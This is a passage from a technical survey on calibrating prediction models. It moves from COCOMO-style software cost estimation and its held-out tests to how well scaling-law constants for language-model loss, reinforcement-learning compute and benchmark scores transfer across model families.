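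*Calibration and Validation of the COCOMO II.1997.0 Cost/Schedule Estimating Model* (Bernheisel, 1997) tests both kinds of correction on four groups of Air Force projects. Recalibrating only the constant *a* gave poor results. In the best group, the average relative error was 33%, and 40% of the estimates were within 25% of the actual effort. Bernheisel then fitted regression lines relating the model's unadjusted estimates to the actual efforts, which improved accuracy in three of the four groups. In the best one, the average relative error was 21%, and 75% of the estimates were within 25% of the actual effort. Each group had only 12 to 19 projects, so the regressions might do worse on new ones.

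### Re-estimating the attribute weights

A full recalibration also estimates how much each attribute matters. COCOMO multiplies its attributes together, so taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum. Ordinary regression can then estimate a weight for each term by minimising the sum of the squared errors.

Boehm's group tried this for the first calibrated version of COCOMO II, released in 1997. They had data from 83 projects (Clark, Devnani-Chulani and Boehm, 1998, *Calibrating the COCOMO II Post-Architecture model*). The model has 22 attributes and two general constants, so they had about three and a half projects for each number they needed to estimate.

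Some of the resulting weights were implausible. In the regression, writing software for reuse in several products came out cheaper than writing it for one, although reusable code needs a more general design and more testing. Boehm and colleagues explain that regression works best with plenty of complete data, no extreme cases and uncorrelated attributes, and that software data rarely meet these conditions. For example, if companies that write reusable code also employ the best programmers, a regression may attribute savings from the programmers' skill to reuse.

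For the 1997 version, the group took a weighted average of the regression's estimates and experts' judgements, with 10% weight on the regression and 90% on the experts. If the experts thought a rating multiplied effort by 1.20 and the regression gave 0.80, for example, the combined value would be 0.9 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 1.16. This removed the implausible effects, but it gave the data the same small weight for every attribute, even those whose effects were clear in the data.

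The next version, released in 2000, used Bayesian analysis, a method for updating prior beliefs with new evidence. It weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation, a measure of uncertainty). For a single attribute, the formula is:

combined value = (expert value × expert precision + data value × data precision) ÷ (expert precision + data precision)

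Two invented attributes show how this differs from a fixed 10% weight. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Attribute | Experts | Regression | Fixed 10% weight on data | Weighted by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data are unclear | 1.20 ± 0.10 | 0.80 ± 0.30 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Data are clear | 1.20 ± 0.10 | 1.40 ± 0.05 | 1.22 | 1.36 |

When the data are unclear, the experts' precision is 1/0.10², or 100, and the regression's is 1/0.30², or about 11. The regression therefore gets 10% of the weight, as it did in 1997. When the data are clear, the regression's precision is 400 and it gets 80% of the weight.

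COCOMO II combines all its attributes at once, so the full calculation uses matrices:

combined weights = (X′X/s² + H)⁻¹ × (X′Xb/s² + Hb*)

Here X contains the attributes of every project, b is the regression's weights, and s² is the variance of its errors. The experts' weights are b* and their precision is H. X′X/s² measures how much information the projects provide about each weight. They provide little about the weight of an attribute that hardly varies between projects, and little for separating the effects of two attributes that usually rise and fall together. In both cases the result stays close to the experts' judgement.

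Sunita Chulani and Boehm collected the expert judgements with the Delphi technique, in which participants answer alone, see the group's answers and answer again. The answers usually move closer together in the second round. Experts who have influenced each other may agree closely and still be wrong, so an analyst who treats their agreement as precision will give their judgement too much weight in the Bayesian calculation.

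The two versions have different constants. The highest rating for reusability increased estimated effort in both, but the multiplier fell from 1.49 in the 1997 version to 1.24 in the 2000 version. The constant a rose from 2.45 to 2.94, while the base exponent fell from 1.01 to 0.91. For a 100,000-line project with every attribute at its middle rating, the estimate fell only 6%, from 495 to 465 person-months. At 1 million lines, the gap is 17%. Different sets of constants can give similar estimates for ordinary projects, so it's hard to tell from those projects which set is right for unusual ones.

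The accuracy of the two versions, as the share of estimates within 30% of actual effort, was:

| Version | Projects | General constants | Level adjusted for each source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, fixed 10% weight | 83 | 52% | 64% |
| 2000, Bayesian | 161, from 18 organisations | 75% | 80% |

Boehm and colleagues cite the 2000 version's higher accuracy as evidence for the Bayesian method. But the number of projects had also nearly doubled, so the new weighting may not explain all of the improvement. Boehm and colleagues recommend that organisations calibrate the model to their own data, since this raised the share from 75% to 80%.

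That gain is only about eight of the 161 projects. The figures also appear to describe the same projects the group used for calibration, as neither the survey nor the CrossTalk article mentions a hold-out test. Giving each organisation its own constant will almost always improve the fit to its past projects, so the 80% doesn't measure how much calibration helps with future projects.

### Tests on projects left out of the calibration

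Daniel Ferens and David Christensen report a more demanding set of tests in the same issue of CrossTalk. They were responding to a result by Gerald Ourada, who had calibrated REVIC, the Air Force's version of COCOMO, on half of 28 military ground projects. The calibrated model's estimates were within 30% of actual effort for 57% of the projects used for calibration, but for only 28% of the others.

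From 1995 to 1997, master's students at the Air Force Institute of Technology wrote ten theses that calibrated nine cost models and tested them on held-out projects. Most of the data came from the Space and Missile Systems Center, whose database covered more than 2,500 programs. The students grouped the programs by type, such as avionics or signal processing, and split each group into calibration and test sets. The early studies used a single random split, which sometimes left only one project for testing. In 1997 the students repeated the split several times and averaged the results. For COCOMO II, for example, they calibrated on a random 80% of each group and tested on the other 20%, five times.

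The table below counts each model's results on each group of projects as one test, and compares the average relative error on held-out projects before and after calibration:

| Model | Tests | Error fell | Error unchanged | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVIC | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SASET | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| PRICE-S | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SEER-SEM | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SLIM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SoftCost-OO | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
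| CHECKPOINT, 1996 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| CHECKPOINT, 1997 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| SAGE | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| COCOMO II | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration reduced the error in 32 of the 51 tests and increased it in 13, but it rarely made a model accurate. Only nine of the calibrated results met Ferens and Christensen's standard, which required, among other things, an average error below 25% and about three quarters of estimates within 25% of the actual value. Seven of the nine came from the 1996 CHECKPOINT study and two from tests with a single held-out project. Ferens and Christensen concluded that calibration had not improved the accuracy of most of the models, and that no model had been shown to come within 25% of the actual value more than about half the time.

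Calibration can greatly reduce a model's error and still leave the model of little use. On 24 held-out military ground projects, it cut the average error of SASET, a government-owned model, from 1,004% to 58%, but no estimate was within 25% of the actual effort before or after. COCOMO II's average error fell by 5 to 11 percentage points in each group, to between 33% and 68%. After calibration, the share of its estimates within 25% of actual effort ranged from 0% to 40%. The 1997 version had achieved a share of 49% on its developers' own data without local adjustment.

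Calibration helped most often where the borrowed constants were very wrong. It reduced the error in 8 of the 10 tests where the error had been above 100%, but in only 11 of the 22 where it had been below 50%. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since a small sample can correct a large level error but may only add noise when the error is small. The evidence is limited, because most tests used a dozen or fewer held-out projects and many drew on the same database.

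CHECKPOINT's results are the hardest to explain. In 1996 Karen Mertes found average errors of 19% or less in all eight groups after calibration, and below 20% in five of them before it. The next year Thomas Shrum tested the model on a database from another Air Force center, using repeated splits for the small groups. Errors ranged from 59% to 121% before calibration and from 37% to 205% after it. Ferens and Christensen could not easily account for the difference. CHECKPOINT measures size in function points and Shrum's database recorded only lines of code, but Mertes had also obtained good results from lines of code. Their best explanation for her strongest result, on business software in COBOL, was that all the data came from one contractor.

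They give similar reasons for the failures. Defence projects recorded costs inconsistently, and the Space and Missile Systems Center's database did not identify the contractors. The Air Force students could therefore calibrate a model to a type of software but usually not to an organisation, and a group such as avionics could mix companies with very different working methods. The second database allowed some tests by contractor, in which SAGE improved for two of the three contractors and got worse for the third. Ferens and Christensen suggest this may be because even one company develops its programs in different ways.

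Shrum's results suggest that narrower groups may help. When he grouped projects by both contractor and programming language, calibration reduced the average error in all four groups. When he grouped them by only one of the two, calibration reduced the error in two of six groups. But the four narrow groups had only five to seven projects in their tests, so this could be chance.

### Choosing similar projects from other companies

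A single company rarely has enough similar projects to form a narrow group. One solution, called relevancy filtering, is to search a shared database for outside projects that resemble the one being estimated and fit a model only on those.

A common version uses nearest neighbours. It treats a project's features, such as its number of web pages and team size, as coordinates, and keeps the outside projects, often ten, that are closest to the new one. The distance calculation leaves out effort, which is not yet known for the new project.

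*When to Use Data from Other Projects for Effort Estimation* (Kocaguneli, Gay and colleagues) found that imported data performed as well as local data when it was filtered, and worse when it wasn't. *A Comparison of Cross- versus Single-company Effort Prediction Models for Web Projects* (Turhan and Mendes) repeated the comparison on 125 web projects from eight companies, each with six to 31 projects. It estimated each company's projects with a regression on that company's own data and with regressions on the other seven companies' data.

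Across all eight companies, the unfiltered outside models were significantly worse than the companies' own, while the filtered ones were not. But the filtered models were not significantly better than the unfiltered ones, so the study doesn't show that filtering improved the outside models.

Simply predicting the median effort of the other companies' projects, ignoring each project's features, was significantly more accurate than either kind of outside regression. Typical errors were still often very large. The median relative error of the companies' own regressions ranged from 55% to nearly 11,000%, partly because some projects took only a few hours. Turhan and Mendes advise web companies to start with a median and build their own model once they have enough data.

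Filtering also fails when similar projects take different amounts of effort, and better measures of similarity cannot fix this. Two companies may build almost identical websites while one takes twice as long. A filter will match their projects because the features are the same, so estimates based on the other company's projects will be wrong by a factor of two. To correct this, the slower company needs actual effort data from at least a few of its own projects.

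### Learning a conversion from outside to local effort

Minku and Yao (2014), in *How to Make Best Use of Cross-Company Data in Software Effort Estimation?*, proposed a method called Dycom that learns this difference directly. It assumes that effort at the local company is roughly a constant multiple of the effort another company would need for the same project. This is a level correction, but Dycom applies it to several outside models and updates it as local projects finish:

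1. Divide the outside projects into groups with high, medium and low productivity, and fit a separate model to each group.
2. When a local project finishes, divide its actual effort by each model's estimate, and use this ratio to update the model's conversion factor.
3. Fit another model on the local projects alone.
4. Estimate a new project as a weighted average of the converted outside estimates and the local model's estimate. After each finished project, halve the weight of every model except the most accurate one, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

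The first local project sets the conversion factor to its own ratio. In the tests, each later project changed it as follows:

new factor = 0.1 × (actual effort ÷ estimate) + 0.9 × old factor

With the three ratios from the level example, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20, the factor would start at 0.20, rise to 0.205 and end at 0.2045. After six projects, the first project's ratio still has 59% of the weight in the factor, so an unusual first project could distort the estimates for a long time.

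Minku and Yao compared Dycom with a local model on five data sets. Both used regression trees, the same kind of model as CART. The local model learned from every finished local project, while Dycom learned the actual effort of only one in ten. This could save money, since actual effort can be much more expensive to collect than features such as size or programming language. The average absolute errors were:

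| Local projects | Outside projects | Local model, all projects | Dycom, one project in ten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 from a software company | 62 from a Finnish bank | 2,441 hours | 2,209 hours | −10% |
| 60 from NASA | 63 from the original COCOMO data | 319 person-months | 162 person-months | −49% |
| 119 from one company, after 2000 | 168 up to 2000 | 2,753 hours | 2,495 hours | −9% |
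| 69 from one company, after 2001 | 224 up to 2001 | 3,622 hours | 2,544 hours | −30% |
| 187 from one company, all dates | 826, all dates | 3,254 hours | 3,123 hours | −4% |

Dycom had a lower error than the local model on every set, and the difference was statistically significant on the first, second and fourth. Dycom also needed much less local data, so even matching the local model would have been useful. The bank and the software company measured program size slightly differently, and the conversion factor could partly correct for this.

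But on every data set, fewer than 30% of Dycom's estimates were within 25% of the actual effort, and on the last three sets this share was lower than the local model's. Those three sets overlap and come from one international database, so they are not independent tests. Dycom also averages several models, which often improves accuracy by itself, so the comparison with a single tree doesn't show how much of the gain came from the conversion.

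Minku, Sarro and colleagues (2015), in *How to Make Best Use of Cross-Company Data for Web Effort Estimation?*, then tested Dycom on 125 web projects from eight companies in the database that Turhan and Mendes had used. With half the local data, it usually did as well as a local model or better. However, Minku and Hou (2017) note that how the user groups the outside projects can significantly affect accuracy. Minku (2019), in *A novel online supervised hyperparameter tuning*, obtained the most competitive results with a simple grouping whose settings changed as new projects finished.

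### Why calibration has to be repeated

A calibrated model can become outdated when a company changes how it works. Dycom's update rule allows for this by giving older projects progressively less influence. With a weight of 0.1 on each new project, the conversion factor needs about seven projects to make half the adjustment to a sudden change in productivity. A weight of 0.3 would reduce this to two, but would also make the factor more sensitive to random variation. If the typical error on a single project is 27%, that variation would move the factor by about 11%, compared with 6% at a weight of 0.1.

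Recording effort for fewer local projects makes the delay longer. If a company records actual effort for only one project in ten, seven updates take 70 finished projects. Dycom also does not use the dates in the outside data. Minku set out to examine this limitation in *Multi-stream Online Transfer Learning for Software Effort Estimation*.

Kocaguneli, Menzies and Mendes (2015), in *Transfer learning in effort estimation*, tested one method for choosing relevant data across companies (195 projects from 51 sources) and across time periods (154 projects from two sources). The method was useful in both cases, and they concluded that it is a mistake to assume that an organisation's old data is irrelevant to its present work. A company can therefore select from its own past projects much as it would from another company's, keeping those that still resemble its current ones.

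In CrossTalk, Boehm's team argues that estimates will not simply become more accurate as a company gathers data. When a company starts on a new kind of software, its productivity is low and its estimates are poor. Both improve with experience. Once the company understands the work well enough to build new products from reusable components, productivity rises faster, but the estimates get worse because the company's old ratings are less relevant and it has little experience judging how much effort reuse will save.

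The same thing can happen again when the company starts buying ready-made components, adopts a specialised language that generates much of the code, or has to connect its products with other large systems. Each change tends to make the work more productive and the estimates temporarily less accurate. The team illustrates this with a schematic graph but gives no measurements, so the argument rests on experience. COCOMO II's published constants still worked on projects finished up to ten years later, which suggests that the loss of accuracy is not always fast or large.

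If methods do change quickly, a company may struggle to recalibrate in time. In the same issue, Richard Stutzke puts the half-life of software engineering knowledge at less than three years. The COCOMO II manual recommends collecting data from five projects, which would take two and a half years for a company that finishes two a year. By then, at Stutzke's rate, almost half of what the company knew at the start would be out of date.

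Sometimes a model needs a new attribute, not just new constants. TRW's original 1978 version of COCOMO had no attribute for software tools, because the company's projects all used similar ones. Then some microprocessor projects cost far more than expected, and an investigation found that the main cause was a lack of tools for those machines. Raising all the estimates would have made those for TRW's other projects too high, so Boehm's group added tools as an attribute. Data from other organisations later confirmed its importance.

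Boehm's team therefore recommends that companies keep collecting cost data and recalibrate or extend their models as their work changes. The developers of COCOMO have had to do the same. Clark (2018), in *COCOMO III Workshop Outbrief*, describes a new Delphi exercise on the model's attributes. The exercise started from an ordinary 128,000-line Java project with an estimate of 610.4 person-months, the same figure that the constants published in 2000 give.

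## Training-loss scaling laws across model families

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants of their training-loss scaling law using only DeepMind's models. If those constants hold for language models in general, labs can use them to plan and outsiders can use them to forecast. Otherwise, each new model family needs its own constants.

The two best-known estimates of how model size should grow with compute disagree. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues put the power at about 0.50, in a paper usually called Chinchilla after the model it introduced. With 1,000 times more compute, Kaplan's exponent implies a model 155 times larger trained on 6.5 times more text, while Chinchilla's implies increasing both about 32 times. Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3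 and several later models, which were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, according to Chinchilla's estimate.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between their results and those of Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Kaplan's team had not matched this decay to the length of each run. Two studies from 2024 found that this explains little of the gap.

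Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, imitated Kaplan's procedure on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time. They did this on two collections of web text, with more than 900 training runs in all. The exponent for the best model size changed as follows:

| Procedure | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
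|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimiser to each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kaplan's own figure before any adjustment was 0.88. The better-known 0.73 includes a correction for batch size.

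The output layer turns a model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest, which makes both model size and compute appear to grow faster than they do. Suppose the best model size really rises from 10 million to 1 billion parameters as compute rises 10,000-fold, an exponent of 0.5. If leaving out the output layer reduces the parameter counts to 1 million and 900 million, size appears to grow 900-fold and compute 90,000-fold, giving an exponent of 0.60.

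The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan's team gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models needed extra text to get through it, so the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with compute and the best model size quickly.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed Chinchilla's law was true and rewrote it without the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and which Kaplan had not counted. They then simulated training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes. A power law fitted to these curves had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, for which the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

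Pearce and Song attribute much of the gap to counting, while Porian and colleagues also needed warm-up and tuning to explain it. They differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, not the original 0.88.

In Porian's table, switching between the two text collections changes the exponent by at most 0.03, whereas the corrections together change it by about 0.34. The law seemed not to transfer between laboratories mostly because of differences in counting and tuning. Both collections are web text, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about code or mathematics.

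Different fits to the same training runs can yield different constants. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the Chinchilla data, and Pearce and Song list both sets of constants. The refit raised B from 411 to 2,085, β from 0.285 to 0.366 and E from 1.69 to 1.82. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, it raises the predicted loss only from 1.92 to 1.97, but cuts the part due to limited text by almost half, from 0.14 to 0.08. A fivefold difference in B between two families is therefore weak evidence that the families really differ.

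### Borrowing constants from another family

Choshen and colleagues made the broadest comparison of families. They collected losses for 485 models in more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT, OLMo, GPT-3, Gopher and Bloom. They took the losses from public data, private correspondence and published graphs, and used them to fit more than 1,000 scaling laws.

All five constants often differed dramatically between families. They did not vary independently, however, and three combinations of them accounted for 99.5% of the variation. In most families the logarithm of A rises in a straight line with α, and the logarithm of B does the same with β. If log A = p + qα, then the loss added by limited size is

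A/N^α = e^p × (e^q/N)^α

When N equals e^q, this equals e^p for any α, so the families' curves all cross at that size. Near it, their losses differ much less than their constants do. The pattern may partly result from fitting, because a fit that cannot separate two constants tends to raise or lower them together, as happened with B and β in the Chinchilla refit. The main exceptions to the pattern were T5-Pile, which has a separate component for reading its input, and four families that trained on the same text several times.

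Choshen and colleagues then tested whether they could reuse some constants from an earlier study for a new family. The number of parameters stays fixed during a training run, so they could not estimate A or α from a single run. They took these two from the earlier study and estimated E, B and β from copies of one smaller model saved at intervals during training (checkpoints). With these constants they predicted the loss of the largest model in the family.

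The borrowed size constants were good enough for most families, but not for T5-Pile. Errors were larger than in the family the constants came from, and larger for bigger models. The extremes they describe are far apart:

| Family | Model used for fitting | Model predicted | Increase in size | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1 billion | 7 billion | 7 times | under 1% |
| OPT | 30 billion | 175 billion | 6 times | 15% |
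| OPT | 13 billion | 175 billion | 13 times | 25% |
| OPT | 8.7 billion | 175 billion | 20 times | 37% |

The size of the jump matters within OPT, but it can't explain why OPT did so much worse than OLMo over a jump of about the same size. A forecaster with one run from a new family would not know whether that family resembled OPT or OLMo.

Training the same model again from a different random start can change its loss by up to about 4%, so Choshen and colleagues regard 4% as the best accuracy anyone should expect from a forecast. A naive forecast, which assumes the large model will do no better than the best small one, was wrong by 18% on average across families. The OLMo forecast is excellent by these standards, but two of the three OPT forecasts have larger errors than the naive forecast's average.

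Even 4% is about as large as the whole penalty for limited model size in the first section's example, so a forecast can meet this standard without showing whether a larger model would have been worth building.

Choshen and colleagues also found ways to reduce the error when fitting a scaling law to a family's own models. Early training is erratic, and ignoring the first 10 billion tokens cut the error for some families, such as OPT and Pythia, from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. A developer can also start training the large model and extrapolate from the partial run, but a reliable estimate may require up to 30% of the full run.

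### Predicting one loss from another

Instead of borrowing constants, a developer can translate a whole curve. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, one of them entirely computer code. They paired models that had the same size and the same number of training tokens but different training data, and found that the two losses follow a simple relation:

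L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the old and new datasets, and E₀ and E₁ are their floors. K rescales the part of the loss above the floor. The exponent κ is the ratio of the two datasets' scaling exponents, so κ = 1 means both losses fall towards their floors at the same rate.

Across all pairs, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. The datasets differed more in level (K) than in slope (κ), but fixing κ at 1 made extrapolations substantially worse. The curves predicted the losses of models trained with 20 times the largest compute budget used to fit them.

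Translating a law from one dataset to another greatly reduces the number of models that need to be trained. For each dataset, Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted a law using only eight models trained on it, plus the full set of models trained on another dataset. These laws explained 98.6% to 99.1% of the variation in loss, almost the same as laws fitted on all 88 models trained on the target dataset. Laws fitted on the eight models alone explained between 45% and 97.5%. The share of variation explained can be high even for an imprecise fit when models range from 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, but the comparison is fair because all three methods were tested on the same models.

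Predictions of loss on the correct answers to test questions varied more in accuracy. For a large model trained on a new dataset, translating from loss on the same test gave an average error of 1.2% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, but 23.1% on the humanities questions of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. On those MMLU questions, translating from training loss instead reduced the error to 2.8%, compared with 4.7% for a scaling law fitted to the new dataset's eight models.

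These models all had the same architecture and training settings. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) varied the other ingredients too, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. The researchers plotted each model's loss on one text collection against its loss on other collections and tests, then changed one ingredient and checked whether the new models fell on the same line as the original ones.

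Changing the training data moved the line substantially, and even removing duplicates from one collection moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or the architecture had little effect, even when Mamba, which processes text differently from a transformer, replaced Llama, which is one. Model size and optimiser settings mattered very little. Two models trained on the same text that reach the same training loss should therefore have similar losses on other data.

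Forecasting from compute with this relation first requires predicting the training loss, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that this step depends on data, architecture and optimiser settings. A laboratory with a better architecture might reach a given loss with half the compute and still follow the same relation. To forecast a laboratory's results, an outsider would need to know both its training data and how efficiently it turns compute into lower loss.

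### Are the exponents universal?

Theorists have since argued over which constants should be the same for all models. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that today's language models share their exponents, which set how fast each loss falls, and that data and architecture change only the coefficients, which set how large it is. On their account, the loss due to limited training falls with exponent 1/3 because of softmax, the function that converts a model's outputs into probabilities. The loss due to limited size also falls with exponent 1/3 if the model has the best ratio of width to depth.

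They support this with losses from Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, three model families from different developers. Most of their fits fix the exponents at the theoretical values and show that the data agree, which is a weaker test than estimating the exponents. They also exclude runs with little training, because the theory is meant only for large, well-trained models. When they estimated the training exponent freely, four Pythia models gave values from 0.31 to 0.37. Over a thousandfold increase in training, the lower exponent would leave a remaining penalty 1.5 times as large as the higher one would. This range is also wider than the differences of up to 13% that Brandfonbrener and colleagues found between datasets, so the Pythia estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of the data.

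The older view is that the exponents come from the data. Models learn common patterns in text early and rare ones late, so the loss falls at a rate set by how quickly the patterns become rarer. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) develops a theory of this kind and raises the possibility that many architectures share a dataset's exponent but differ in their coefficients. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that exponents appear to depend more on data than on architecture, and that theory only partly explains why. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) also finds no principled account of when exponents should change.

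Some results fit neither view neatly. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists experiments in which architecture changed the exponents, including one on models that predict the forces between atoms. In a comparison of ten language-model architectures, the best design at a small size was not always the best at a larger one. In machine translation, by contrast, the exponent for data stayed mostly stable when researchers changed the architecture, filtered the text or added noise, but it got worse when they added machine-translated text.

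Even if Liu and Gore are right, a laboratory could not plan with borrowed constants alone. In their theory, the best number of training tokens per parameter is the cube of the ratio between the data and size coefficients, so a borrowed ratio that is 20% too high makes the recommended number 73% too high. Local data could correct the ratio, as it does the level of a cost model.

### Reinforcement-learning compute

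Developers now spend large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning after the initial training. The model attempts problems, usually ones whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Researchers measure performance as a success rate, so they commonly fit the same kind of S-curve that they use for benchmark scores.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* is the largest published test and used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. It fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run and correctly predicted the success rate up to 100,000 hours. The prediction covered a single setup, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

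The same experiments suggest that the constants would transfer poorly. Doing the final layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, while three repeats of an identical run differed by only about 2 points either way. But this change made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model when combined with the team's other improvements. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a forecast based on a curve from a lab that used shorter answers would be too optimistic at first and too pessimistic later. The team left scaling laws that cover different models to future work.

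*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that a formula developed on Qwen2.5 models also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, explaining more than 99% of the variation. But the researchers re-estimated the constants for Llama, so only the formula's form transferred. Performance also differed, with the largest Llama model peaking at about 50% on the held-out problems and a Qwen model of similar size at about 59%.

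Some of this difference may be predictable from the initial training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower loss before reinforcement learning had higher success rates after the same amount of it, and models trained on more tokens beforehand improved faster. If this holds across laboratories, a forecaster could estimate both the level and the slope of a new model's curve before reinforcement learning begins. There is less evidence on ceilings, because only the runs with 20-million-parameter models had enough data to estimate them.

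Forecasting across subjects is harder. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on mathematics, fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. They repeated this with a mix of mathematics and code. The forecasts held for mathematics but were unreliable for coding and planning.

A forecaster at step 200 also could not have told which functional form to use, because a straight line in the logarithm of compute and an S-curve fitted the data up to that point almost equally well. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

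Cheng and colleagues also gave the same mathematics training to a Gemma model. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. A curve fitted to one family could therefore slope the wrong way for another, and shifting it up or down would not correct the slope.

The clearest example of a scaling law whose exponent transfers but whose coefficient does not comes from outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.44 in one game and 0.43 in the other, but the coefficients differed by a factor of ten. At a budget of 10^17 operations, the best model for Starpilot was about 15 times larger than the best for Craftax, so applying one game's formula to the other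 would give a badly wrong model size.

Not every exponent matched. The exponent for the best batch size was 0.39 in Starpilot and 0.26 in Craftax. In Craftax, the best model size also fell over one stretch of increasing compute, although it rose overall. Zheng and colleagues conclude that scaling laws need not exist for every environment.

### What outsiders cannot check

To test a loss law on a new family, a researcher needs each model's size, its number of training tokens and its loss on a known text, preferably at several points in training. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish these figures together or the laws they fit to them. People outside these labs therefore cannot tell whether the current models follow the published exponents, or whether the constants changed when a lab changed its data between generations.

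Better data, a better architecture and more compute can all lower a model's loss, so a single published loss isn't enough to separate their effects. Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. If one tokenizer splits a text into 10% fewer tokens than another, the same total loss is about 11% higher per token. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore measure loss per byte of text.

The public evidence may also be unrepresentative. Choshen and colleagues could include only developers who had released their losses or were willing to share them, and a laboratory has little reason to publicise a model family that scaled badly. They ask developers to release losses and test results from several checkpoints, even for models that stay private. Without such records, researchers have to use what they can recover, as Liu and Gore did when they analysed Chinchilla using losses that other researchers had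 reconstructed.

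## Predicting benchmark scores for a family the fit has not seen

Outsiders can get benchmark scores more easily than training losses, but the scores are harder to predict for a new model family because they depend on more than how well a model predicts text.

### Why scores transfer less easily than losses

On a four-option multiple-choice test, models that are too weak for the test all score about 25%. Some of these models may have much lower losses than others, but their scores hardly differ, so the scores are little help in predicting how larger models from the same families will do.

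Suppose two small models from different families score 26% and 28%. In both families, the large model's log-odds of knowing an answer are 4 higher than the small one's. An S-curve that starts at 25% then gives the large models scores of 57% and 77%. The two-point gap between the small models could easily be chance on a test of a few hundred questions, but it becomes a 20-point gap in the forecasts. Near the ceiling, large differences in ability produce very small differences in scores.

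The same model can also get different scores on the same test. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, collected results from papers, technical reports and leaderboards, and found that a model's scores typically varied by up to 10 points between studies. The usual explanations are differences in prompts, model versions and the number of test questions. A forecaster who combines scores from several laboratories may therefore mistake a difference in prompts for a difference between families. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, reduces this problem by giving every model the same questions in the same order.

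After the initial training run, developers often tune a base model to follow instructions, which uses little extra compute but can change some scores a lot. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) found that this tuning greatly improved instruction following in all the families they plotted, but had mixed effects on reasoning. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a base model and its tuned version as members of different families.

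Even base models trained with similar compute can get quite different scores, which a formula based on compute alone cannot predict.

### From benchmarks to skills and back

Fitting a separate curve for every family on every benchmark would require several models from each family, and developers often release only a few sizes. The main alternative shares most of the constants between families:

1. Collect many models' scores on many benchmarks, and use the correlations between benchmarks to reduce them to a few underlying skills. Models that do well on one mathematics test usually do well on another, so a single skill can cover both.
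2. Relate each skill to the model's size and amount of training text, with a separate constant for each family.
3. Convert the skills back into a score on each benchmark.

Sloth, a scaling law for skills, estimates all of this in one fit. Its basic version has the form:

skill = a + p × log N + q × log D + r × log N × log D

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−x))

As before, N is parameters, D is training tokens and g is the score from guessing. Each family has its own constant a, while p, q and r are the same for every family. The last term in the skill formula lets the benefit of more training tokens depend on model size. The value x is the sum of the skills, weighted by how much each matters on the benchmark, plus a constant for that benchmark.

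A single small model is enough to estimate the family constant. Suppose a four-option test depends on one skill with a weight of 1, and for an average family the formula gives x = −1 for a small model (a score of 45%) and x = 1 for a large one (80%). If the new family's small model scores 55%, its x is −0.4, so the family's constant is 0.6 above average. Adding 0.6 to the large model's x raises its forecast from 80% to 87%.

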